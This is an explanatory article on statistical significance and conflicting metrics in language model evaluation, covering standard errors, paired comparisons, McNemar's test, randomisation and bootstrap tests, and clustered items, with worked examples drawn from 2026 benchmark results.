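# Statistical significance and conflicting metrics in language model evaluation

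## What it means to say that one model scores higher than another

Language model evaluation means giving AI models a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring their answers. Developers publish scores when they release a model, independent companies publish their own tables, and researchers, buyers and regulators use both to judge which model is more capable or safer. But a gap between two scores may be due to chance, since a different set of questions would have produced somewhat different scores. Another way of scoring may also rank the same models differently.

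The figures OpenAI published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 include a typical narrow lead. Vellum, which makes tools for building AI applications, reproduces the scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks: 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The difference of 1.4 percentage points amounts to fewer than two tasks. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Independent tables also contain narrow leads. On 6 October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04%.

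### Items, metrics, judges and systems

An item is one question, task or prompt in a test set. DeepSWE, for example, has 113 items. A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs on a test set into a number. The simplest metric is the share of items answered correctly. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but to grade an essay or a piece of advice, testers often use a judge, which is a language model or classifier whose mistakes become part of the score.

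Tables list models, but each score belongs to a system, which consists of the model, its prompt, its settings and its harness (the software that presents the items, supplies tools and collects the answers). For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions under its safety policies, and Vals AI tested it with an option that passes each refused question to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Fable 5 alone scored 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. A table that listed either score under only the name "Claude Fable 5" would mislead some readers.

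### How much chance is in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test set as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar items. Another draw would give another score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error, and for items that are simply right or wrong, with a score *s* on *n* items, it is

SE = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

For Astra on DeepSWE this gives √(0.741 × 0.259 / 113), or 4.1 points, and for Sol 4.2 points. Halving the error takes four times as many items. (Neither published score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 113, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts per task. In that case the formula somewhat overstates the error.)

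A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which gives 66.0% to 82.2% for Astra and 64.5% to 80.9% for Sol. If testers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the whole pool. Some publishers print error bars, which change how readers interpret a ranking. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores on a software engineering benchmark of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for Opus 4.8, each give or take about six points. The next three models score between 40.8% and 41.5%, and their order could easily be due to chance.

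A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two systems do not differ. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. A rough test for DeepSWE treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. The standard error of the difference is then √(4.1² + 4.2²), about 5.9 points, and the p-value is about 0.81. Two equally good systems would show a gap of 1.4 points or more, in either direction, about four times in five.

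The significance level is a threshold that the analyst sets in advance, usually at 0.05. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is at or below that threshold. A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result when no true difference exists. At a level of 0.05, this happens in about 5 of every 100 comparisons between equal systems. A false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to detect a true difference. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. With 113 tasks, a true difference of 3 points would usually go undetected. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 reduces false positives to 1 in 100 but increases false negatives.

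A p-value does not measure how large a difference is. The effect size does, either as a plain gap in points or as that gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Riezler and Hagmann's slides on significance testing give the standardised effect size beside each p-value. For example, one translation system's improvement over its baseline has a p-value of 0.000332 and an effect size of 1.24. Both numbers are necessary because the p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. In an example Miller invented, the model "Galleon" leads "Dreadnought" by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions and trails it by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark of 164, but only the 2.5-point gap is significant.

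### Comparing item by item

The rough DeepSWE calculation didn't use the fact that both models attempted the same 113 tasks. Some tasks are hard for nearly every system and some are easy, and this shared difficulty moves both scores in the same direction. A paired comparison removes this effect by taking the difference between the two systems on each item. The invented results below are for two pairs of systems on 500 items. The first pair has the same two scores as the second, but the results lead to different conclusions.

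| | Systems that mostly agree | Systems that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 375 | 330 |
| Only A right | 25 | 70 |
| Only B right | 10 | 55 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 45 |
| Scores of A and B | 80% and 77% | 80% and 77% |
| 95% interval for A's lead, in points | 0.7 to 5.3 | −1.4 to 7.4 |
| p-value | 0.017 | 0.21 |

Items that both systems get right, or both get wrong, favour neither. The evidence about which system is better comes from the discordant items, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong. If the systems were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The left-hand column has 35 discordant items, and 35 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 about 1.7% of the time. The right-hand column has 125, and a split at least as uneven as 70 to 55 would occur about 21% of the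 time.

The intervals come from a formula in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026). With *a* items that only A gets right, *b* that only B gets right and *n* items in all,

SE = √( (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*)² / *n* ) / *n*

For the left-hand column, this gives √(35 − 225/500) / 500, or about 1.2 points, compared with 2.6 if the pairing is ignored. The gain varies widely in real data. The same paper used 100 shared questions to compare models before and after further training, and its paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. Miller explains that the more strongly two systems' scores correlate across items, the more of the chance error cancels in the difference. Pairing needs no extra questions, but it does need item-by-item results, which a table of overall scores leaves out.

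Pairing also makes the overlap of two error bars a poor test of significance. In the left-hand column, A's interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5% and B's from 73.3% to 80.7%. The intervals overlap so much that each contains the other system's score, but the difference is still significant.

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap would be misleading even if the two models were tested on separate sets of items. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This is less than the sum of the two standard errors, so error bars can touch even when the difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give the example of two independent intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the p-value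 for the difference is 0.03. In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on comparing ecological samples, checking for overlap came closest to reproducing a test at the 0.05 level when the intervals were about 84% rather than 95%.

If two models' 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference between their scores is significant at the 0.05 level, given the same assumptions. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which ranks 14 models on writing software tests, counts a leading model as distinguishable from the runner-up when their intervals do not overlap. This rule is conservative and will miss some real differences. The paper also uses McNemar's test, a standard paired test based only on the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

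### Common misreadings of a p-value

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the systems are equal, so it cannot also give the probability that they are. Many people mistakenly read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the systems are equal, or a 3% chance that luck alone produced the gap. The American Statistical Association rejected both readings in its 2016 statement of principles. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists those principles.

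The probability that a significant result is a mistake depends on how often real differences occur. Suppose a team tries 1,000 changes to a prompt, of which 100 really help and 900 do nothing, and that its test detects half of the real improvements. At a significance level of 0.05, the team will find about 50 real improvements and 45 false ones. Nearly half of its significant results are mistakes, even though the false positive rate is 5%.

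A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two systems are equal either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose and compared the top five with one another on 500 items. All ten comparisons were non-significant, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.34. The paper correctly concludes that this benchmark alone cannot separate the leaders, which is a much weaker claim than saying they are equal. In the right-hand column of the table above, where the p-value is 0.21, the data are compatible both with A being slightly worse than B and with A being seven points better.

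A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. If two systems disagreed on 7 items in 100, as in the left-hand column, a lead of 0.1 percentage points would be significant on a test set of 300,000 items, but hardly any user would notice it.

Experts make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 80.0% of methodology instructors and 89.7% of research psychologists gave at least one wrong answer to six true-or-false questions about a significant result. How a result is reported makes some difference. Among Australian students in the review, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when shown a significance test, compared with 13% when shown a confidence interval. This is a good reason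 to report the confidence interval for a difference beside its p-value.

Greenland and colleagues caution that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not only on the null hypothesis. One such assumption is that nobody picked the comparison for publication because it came out well.

### Three claims in "A is better than B"

In its most modest sense, "A scores higher than B" means that A did better on the items tested. Anyone can verify this by reading the scores. Astra, for example, scored higher than Sol on DeepSWE. But a language model may answer the same item differently on another run, so repeating the test could shrink or reverse a small lead.

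A broader claim is that A would do better on similar items. A significance test can address this claim, and most readers of a leaderboard have something like it in mind. The result is reliable only to the extent that the items resemble a random draw from the pool of interest. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of such questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

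No test on benchmark scores can establish the still stronger claim that A is better for a purpose. A software company choosing a model also needs to know whether the benchmark's tasks resemble its own work, what the model costs, and how much damage its failures do. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton submission to NIST that draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient." It describes its findings as preliminary, but they agree with field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and results in deployment. OpenAI makes a claim about a purpose when it describes Astra as the best model for software engineering, but the DeepSWE lead alone supports only the claim about those 113 tasks.

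### Two metrics, two orders

Even a model with a statistically significant lead on one metric may trail on another. Four systems in Vellum's comparison have scores on both Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's command line, and version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The ranks in brackets are among these four.

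| System | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% (1st) | 61.2 (4th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% (2nd) | 65.7 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% (3rd) | 63.1 (2nd) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% (4th) | 62.1 (3rd) |

Astra is first on one metric and last on the other. Some of this may be noise. Its lead of 1.9 points over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench needs a significance test before anyone tries to explain it.

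Other reversals are harder to attribute to chance. Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, uses the votes to rate models on each kind of work. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reprints its ratings for late November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 overall, by 1527 ± 10 to 1502 ± 8, but Fable 5.2 leads in front-end web development, by 1822 ± 15 to 1769 ± 15. The intervals do not overlap in either comparison. (Fable 5.2 ran at different effort settings on the two lists, so they do not compare exactly the same systems.) More votes would make both leads more certain but would not remove the disagreement.

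Metrics can also disagree about a single set of answers. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Its greater readiness to answer helped it in one respect and hurt it in another, and the two models' composite scores came out level. In other cases the ranking can flip. Suppose, hypothetically, that model X answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while model Y answers 70, gets 55 right and declines the rest. X scores higher on share correct, 60% to 55%, but Y scores higher on right answers minus wrong ones, 40 to 20. A user who checks every answer might reasonably prefer X, while one who acts on the answers unchecked should probably prefer Y.

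## Running an approximate randomisation test

The approximate randomisation test checks whether chance could explain a gap between two systems' scores, and it works for almost any metric. It starts by assuming that the systems do not differ, which would make their outputs interchangeable. For each item, the analyst randomly decides whether to swap the two outputs, then recomputes both systems' scores and repeats the process many times. If these random swaps rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

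*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces randomisation tests to Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 assumed that an analyst would use every possible rearrangement of the data. In 1957 Dwass proposed drawing a random sample of rearrangements instead, which makes the test approximate. Eric Noreen's 1989 textbook on computer-intensive tests gave the standard account of the method. Chinchor and colleagues used it in 1993 to compare entries in the Message Understanding Conference, an evaluation of programs that extract information from text.

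Around 2000, the usual significance tests treated two systems' results as independent. In *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, Yeh (2000) found that they seldom are. The results were positively correlated in all 40 comparisons between variants of one program for finding grammatical relations. At a correlation of 0.5, a test that assumes independence needs a gap about 41% larger to reach the same level of significance. Yeh recommended randomisation for metrics that simpler paired tests could not handle. In *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, Riezler and Maxwell (2005) applied the randomisation test to machine translation and published it as a few lines of pseudocode. Researchers still cite that version. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether language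 learners' mistakes in a prompt change a model's answers. Other papers call the randomisation test a paired permutation test or a sign-flip test.

### The steps

1. Score both systems on the same items and compute the gap. For a two-sided test, which counts a lead by either system, ignore the gap's sign.
2. For each item, swap the two systems' outputs with probability one half.
3. Recompute both scores and the gap.
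4. If the new gap is at least as large as the real one, add 1 to a count *c*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *R* times, then compute

*p* = (*c* + 1) / (*R* + 1)

Each item keeps its own two outputs throughout, and only the labels "A" and "B" move, so this is a paired comparison.

### A six-point lead

Suppose A gets 70 of 100 items right and B gets 64, with ten discordant items, of which A alone gets eight right and B alone gets two. Swaps on the other 90 items change neither score. The swap-or-stay decisions on the ten discordant items have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, few enough to count exactly. The gap is at least six items in either direction when one system ends up with at least eight of the ten. This happens in 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) = 112 outcomes, so the exact p-value is 112/1,024, or 0.109. A simulation with 9,999 shuffles would produce about 1,094 such gaps and give almost the same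 p-value.

The same six-point lead can give quite different p-values:

| | Few discordant items | Many discordant items | Twice as many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A right, B right | 70, 64 | 70, 64 | 140, 128 |
| Discordant items | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Split between A and B | 8 to 2 | 18 to 12 | 16 to 4 |
| Exact p-value | 0.109 | 0.36 | 0.012 |

With 30 discordant items, a split of 18 to 12 could easily arise by chance. The lead becomes significant on 200 items with the same rate of disagreement as in the first column. A six-point lead on 100 items is significant at the 0.05 level only if A gets every item right that B gets right. A split of 6 to 0 gives p = 0.031, but 7 to 1 gives 0.070.

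The phrase "at least as large" in step 4 can change the result of a small test. In the first column, 90 of the 1,024 outcomes produce a gap of exactly six items. Counting only larger gaps would give p = 22/1,024, or 0.021, and make the result wrongly appear significant. Rounding in decimal arithmetic can cause the same error, so comparing whole numbers of items is safer than comparing percentages.

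### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong scores, the randomisation test reduces to the coin-toss calculation in the previous section. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, and it is also a sign test. If A alone gets *a* items right and B alone gets *b*, with *a* larger than *b*, the two-sided p-value is

*p* = 2 × Pr( Binomial(*a* + *b*, ½) ≥ *a* )

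No simulation is necessary. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this formula to compare a Yiddish language model with one of Meta's Llama models.

Large gaps on small test sets are often not statistically significant under this test. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on setting up software to run on a server. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 18 of 25 tasks alone and 23 when an engineer directed it, a gap of 20 percentage points. But the two results differed on only seven tasks, with the engineer succeeding on six and the model alone on one, which gives a p-value of 0.125.

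Many programs replace the exact calculation with a chi-squared approximation when there are enough discordant items, but the threshold varies. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses the exact test below 10 discordant items, while the Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses it below 25. For the 8-to-2 split, the exact value is 0.109. The approximation gives 0.114 with the usual correction for small counts and 0.058 without it, so an analyst who leaves out the correction could mistake a weak result for a borderline one.

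Speed is no longer a good reason to approximate. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) presents a way to compute the exact p-value for a difference in accuracy without listing every pattern of swaps. It took about a tenth of a second on 10,000 sentences, while 20,000 random shuffles took ten times as long. The method also covers items with several right-or-wrong parts, such as a sentence in which a system labels every word.

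Some papers report one-sided p-values, which count only gaps in the direction the researchers hoped for. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) does this when comparing a new method of passing information from one language model to another against an existing method. The 8-to-2 split would have a one-sided p-value of 0.055, half its two-sided p-value. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the researchers chose the direction before they saw the results, and readers need to know whether a p-value is one-sided or two-sided.

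### The added 1 and the number of shuffles

The 1 in the formula stands for the real data. If the systems do not differ, the real arrangement is one more random arrangement, so there are *R* + 1 in all. The real gap is then equally likely to have any rank among them, apart from ties, and the chance that it is in the top 5% is at most 5%. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that this argument works for any number of shuffles.

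The simpler formula *c*/*R* produces too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth show that, with 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, its false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 10,000 shuffles the rate is only 5.01%, so the mistake hardly matters for a single test at that threshold. It matters more when researchers run thousands of tests and look for very small p-values. In one of Phipson and Smyth's examples, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a p-value of exactly zero and will remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

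The error is still common. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026) divides *c* by *R*, as does Zmigrod and colleagues' published pseudocode for random shuffling. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces zeros with 0.0001, but this leaves its other p-values slightly too small. With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value from 10,000 shuffles is 1/10,001. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states this minimum. This is helpful because a p-value at the minimum means only that no shuffle matched the real gap. Finding how much smaller the exact value is would take more shuffles.

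Because the shuffles are random, the p-value has a simulation error of its own. Its standard error is about

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *R* )

Near p = 0.05, the standard error of the estimated p-value is 0.007 with 1,000 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000. If the exact p-value is 0.045, a test with 1,000 shuffles would give a p-value above 0.05 for about a quarter of random seeds, compared with less than 1% for a test with 9,999 shuffles. Yeh used 1,048,576 shuffles and ran them twice as a check. About 10,000 shuffles are enough for most comparisons, but a result close to the threshold needs more. Extra shuffles reduce only the simulation error, so they cannot make up for having too few items.

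Using 9,999 shuffles is slightly preferable to using 10,000. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding shuffles can slightly reduce a test's power. At a threshold of 0.05, both numbers allow at most 499 gaps as large as the real one, so the extra shuffle can only make significance harder to reach. The paper's rule is to choose *R* so that (*R* + 1) times the threshold is a whole number. By its bound, using 10,000 loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of power, so nobody needs to rerun an old test for this reason.

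### Metrics that are not averages

Accuracy is an average of item scores. Swapping two outputs reverses the sign of that item's difference and leaves the rest alone, so a program can flip signs without rescoring anything. Many other metrics do not work this way. Precision is the share of a system's findings that are correct, recall is the share of the correct answers that it found, and the F-score combines them:

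F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BLEU, a metric for machine translation, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Testers normally add up the counts over the whole test set before computing these metrics.

Suppose that on one document, A reports a single name, correctly, while B reports four names and gets two right. On a second document, A reports nine names and gets one right, while B reports six and gets three right. A's average precision per document is 56% and B's is 50%. But A's precision over the whole test set is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and B's is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Flipping the signs of the document-level differences would test average precision per document, which is the wrong metric and puts A ahead.

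Swapping the counts and recomputing the metric fixes this. If a shuffle swaps the second document, A has 1 + 3 = 4 correct names out of 1 + 6 = 7, a precision of 57%. B has 2 + 1 = 3 out of 4 + 9 = 13, or 23%. The shuffled gap of 34 points is larger than the real gap of 30, so it adds 1 to *c*. For BLEU, Riezler and Maxwell swap each sentence's translation length, number of word sequences and number of matches, and recompute the score from the new totals.

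Yeh's main example compares two methods of finding grammatical relations in a text that contains 103 of them. Method I found 47 correct relations and 48 spurious ones, while method II found 25 correct and 14 spurious. The test shuffles the 86 relations that only one method reported. The p-values below are one-sided and come from 1,048,576 shuffles.

| Metric | Method I | Method II | Shuffles with a gap at least as large | p-value |
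|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.6% | 24.3% | 96 | 0.00009 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 64.1% | 25,770 | 0.025 |
| F-score | 47.5% | 35.2% | 14,794 | 0.014 |

Each method is significantly better than the other on at least one metric, so the disagreement between precision and recall is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in precision would not have been significant under an ordinary chi-squared test, which ignores the pairing. The two-sided p-value from that test was between 0.10 and 0.20, while a two-sided randomisation test on the same data gave a p-value below 0.04.

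Riezler and Maxwell compared a translation system with a modified version on 2,000 sentences. The modified version scored higher on NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences, but lower on BLEU and on an F-score for grammatical relations. The NIST gain was highly significant (p < 0.0001), while the other two differences had p-values of 0.158 and 0.424. The metrics appeared to conflict, but there was only weak evidence that the modification lowered either BLEU or the F-score.

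### What a significant result means

The test's central assumption is exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, each item's pair of outputs would have been just as likely with the labels reversed. Zmigrod and colleagues describe this as the label "A" or "B" carrying no information about the output. The test also assumes that the items are independent of one another, because it randomly decides whether to swap the labels separately for each item.

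A small p-value is evidence against this null hypothesis as a whole. For right-or-wrong scores, that is the same as evidence of unequal accuracy.

With graded scores, the test can give a small p-value even when two systems have the same true average. Suppose system A scores one point higher than B on 90% of items and nine points lower on the rest, so that their true averages are equal. A random test set of ten items has a 35% chance of containing none of the items where A scores lower. A would then win all ten, and p would be 2/1,024, or 0.002. It would be correct to conclude that the systems differ, but not that A has the higher average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore lists symmetry as a condition for its sign-flip test of average quality. The difference between the systems' scores on an item must be as likely to fall a given distance above the true average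 difference as the same distance below it. The problem is less serious with large test sets, but with a small one an analyst should look at the distribution of differences before relying on the p-value.

The randomisation test does not assume that the items are a representative sample. It keeps the items fixed and shuffles only the labels, so it can be valid even for a set of hand-picked prompts. However, as Riezler and Maxwell note, it does not support formal inference about a wider population.

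Nor does the test directly produce a confidence interval. Every shuffle imitates a world without any difference, so the shuffled gaps centre on zero. Their spread shows how large a gap chance could produce, but it does not show which true gaps are compatible with the data. Chandrahas's library therefore adds an interval from the bootstrap, which resamples the items instead of swapping labels. One sample result is a lead of 3.4 points on 1,319 items, with p = 0.025 and an interval from 0.5 to 6.3 points. (The bootstrap can also supply a p-value, though Riezler and Maxwell found it more likely to report a difference between equivalent systems.)

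### Related items and repeated answers

Items are often not independent. Several questions may concern the same passage, or several tasks may be variants of one template. A system that fails one is then likely to fail the others, and treating them as separate evidence makes p too small. Yeh, who left the problem for future work in 2000, illustrated it with five tosses of a fair coin. The chance that all five land on a given side is 1/32 if the tosses are independent, but higher if they tend to agree. The problem is easy to overlook. For example, *MameLoshnLM* counts each word as a separate item when it tests how well models find dictionary forms, although words from the same sentence may well be related.

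The standard solution is to swap whole clusters. One coin toss decides whether to swap all the items in a cluster or none of them, which preserves any relationship between them. This can change the conclusion. Take the 200-item example above, with 20 discordant items split 16 to 4 and p = 0.012. Suppose those 20 items come from five passages with four questions each, and A won every question on four passages and B won every question on the fifth. There are then 2⁵ = 32 possible swap patterns, of which 12 give a gap at least as large as the observed one, so p rises to 0.375.

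FDE-Bench has 136 tasks in 14 families, and tasks in the same family share much of their structure. Ding and colleagues therefore swapped the two models' results by whole family, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, and checked them all. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 75.0% of the tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 52.9%. Only 24 patterns produced a gap at least that large, so p is 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 came second with 72.8%, and 9,728 patterns produced a gap at least as large as the one between it and Gemini 3.6 Flash. That gives a p-value of 0.59, so the results do not establish which of the top two is better.

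With very few clusters, the test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. With five, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, even if A wins every one. With six, the minimum is 0.031. When few rearrangements are possible, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* relies mainly on an effect-size threshold fixed in advance and treats the p-value as supporting evidence. That seems sensible if the researchers did fix the threshold before seeing the data.

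Repeated answers to one item also form a cluster. Because a model's answers vary, testers often run each question several times. Suppose the two systems in the first worked example each answered all 100 questions five times, and neither changed an answer. Counting each answer as a separate item would give 50 discordant items, split 40 to 10, and a p-value of about 0.00002 instead of 0.109, even though the systems still differed on only ten questions.

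The correct procedure is to combine each system's answers to a question into one value, such as the share that are right, and to swap those values between the systems. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* follows this principle. It presents most questions in two versions to control for the order of the answer options, and takes the most common of five sampled answers to each version. The test then swaps the results from both versions together, so each question counts once.

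## Choosing between randomisation, bootstrap and formula-based tests

Besides the randomisation test, evaluation tools use the bootstrap, the paired t and z tests, the Wilcoxon test and Bayesian analysis to compare two systems. With a few hundred items, most of these methods give nearly the same p-value for a difference between two averages. Their results can differ more on small test sets, and some of the methods measure different things. The table shows the results of five methods on the earlier example, in which A leads by six points on 100 items and the ten discordant items split 8 to 2.

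| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation test | How often chance would produce a gap this large if the outputs were interchangeable | p = 0.109 |
| Shifted bootstrap | How often a new sample of items would produce a gap this large if the true difference were zero | p = 0.075 |
| Paired t test | The same, if average differences follow a bell curve | p = 0.057 |
| Paired bootstrap | How often A leads when the analyst redraws the items | 96.7% of resamples |
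| Bayesian analysis | How probable it is that A is better, given a starting assumption | 96.7% |

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one test set to another. It treats the available items as a stand-in for the whole pool of possible items. The analyst draws a new test set of the same size from them with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the metric on the new set. After 1,000 or more resamples, the middle 95% of the recomputed values form a 95% confidence interval.

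In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004), Koehn applied the bootstrap to BLEU. The usual standard error formula doesn't work for BLEU because BLEU is not an average of sentence scores. One Spanish-to-English system scored 28.9% on 30,000 sentences. Koehn divided those sentences into 100 test sets of 300 and computed a bootstrap interval from each. Of the 100 intervals, 97 contained the score on the full set.

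The sentences in those test sets came from all parts of the text, and the scores ranged from 27% to 31%. Scores for blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, which tend to share a topic and style, ranged from 21% to 37%. Resampling cannot correct for an unrepresentative test set because it only redraws the same items.

The paired bootstrap scores both systems on each resample and counts how often each one leads. Koehn concludes that a system is better if it leads in at least 95% of resamples. The Spanish system led a Danish-to-English one by 2.0 BLEU points on the full set, and the method found it better on 65 of the 100 small test sets. A Portuguese system led the Danish one by only 0.5 points, and the method gave the right conclusion on 12 test sets and the wrong conclusion on one. Test sets of 100 sentences produced more false conclusions, and Koehn suggests that 100 sentences may be too few.

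Conclusions drawn at a confidence level between 95% and 97.9% were right 98% of the time across nine pairs of systems and several test set sizes. This is encouraging, but every pair differed by at least half a BLEU point on the full test set, so the experiment cannot show how often the method wrongly finds a difference between equal systems.

Koehn's 95% rule is also more lenient than a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. If two systems are equal, either one could reach 95% by chance, so the rule produces a false positive about 10% of the time. Raising the threshold to 97.5% corrects this. In the 8-to-2 example, A leads in 96.7% of resamples, B leads in 1.4% and the rest are ties. A meets the 95% threshold and so counts as better, although the 95% bootstrap interval for its lead, 0 to 12 points, includes zero.

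The shifted bootstrap produces an ordinary p-value. The analyst subtracts the average resampled gap from every resampled gap, which centres them on zero, and counts how many are at least as large as the observed gap in either direction. This assumes the gaps would have the same spread and shape if the systems were equal. Riezler and Maxwell quote a warning from Noreen's textbook that the test may reject the null hypothesis because the assumed shape is wrong, even when the true difference is zero.

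### Is the bootstrap too lenient?

Riezler and Maxwell compared the shifted bootstrap with the randomisation test on translation systems that they had built to be nearly equivalent, using slightly different sets of features that carried the same information. They tested the first system against each of the other five on the NIST metric. The last row of the table doubles their bootstrap p-values.

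| Systems compared | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.028 |
| Bootstrap, as published | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Bootstrap, doubled | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.026 |

The published bootstrap values are about half the randomisation values. Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap was more likely to produce false positives, and later papers often cited this result.

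Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, found a simpler explanation for the bootstrap's lower p-values. The published bootstrap procedure takes the absolute size of each resampled score difference, subtracts the average and counts the results that are at least as large as the real difference. A resampled difference far below the average becomes negative and never counts, so the test is one-tailed. The randomisation test in the same paper is two-tailed. Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes the two tests comparable and brings their p-values close together. In two of the five comparisons, the doubled value is slightly higher than the randomisation value.

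The original experiment was weak evidence about false positives. The randomisation test also gave p-values of 0.05 or lower in four of the five comparisons, so either both tests were producing false positives or the systems were not quite equivalent. The five comparisons are also not independent, because they all involve system 1.

Graham and colleagues then tested the methods on translation systems entered in the WMT 2012 competition. They collected more than 140,000 human ratings of adequacy and fluency and used them to decide whether one system in each pair was significantly better than the other. With BLEU and a 0.05 threshold, the randomisation test, the shifted bootstrap and the paired bootstrap all reached the same conclusions. For Spanish to English, they agreed with the human ratings on 53 of 66 pairs of systems, or 80%. For English to Spanish, they agreed on 34 of 55, or 62%, with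 a 95% interval from 48% to 75%. Across four metrics and three thresholds, the tests never differed on more than two pairs.

So the choice of test hardly mattered, while the choice of metric may have mattered a great deal. For English to Spanish, none of the four metrics did significantly better than a coin toss. Graham and colleagues comment that no significance test can make up for a flawed metric. (Some of the disagreements may come from the human ratings, which have sampling error of their own.)

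Research on search engines supports the same conclusion. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compared 18,820 pairs of entries to TREC, a series of search evaluations. Each entry had a score on 50 search topics. Once they had excluded pairs that were very different according to every test, p-values from the randomisation test, the shifted bootstrap and the paired t test typically differed by about 0.01. The bootstrap p-values were biased slightly low, and adding 0.005 to each improved the agreement.

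A little algebra explains at least part of this bias. If *dᵢ* is the difference between the two systems' scores on item *i*, and *d̄* is the average difference over *n* items, the two methods produce gaps with these standard deviations:

Randomisation: √( Σ*dᵢ*² ) / *n*

Bootstrap: √( Σ*dᵢ*² − *n* *d̄*² ) / *n*

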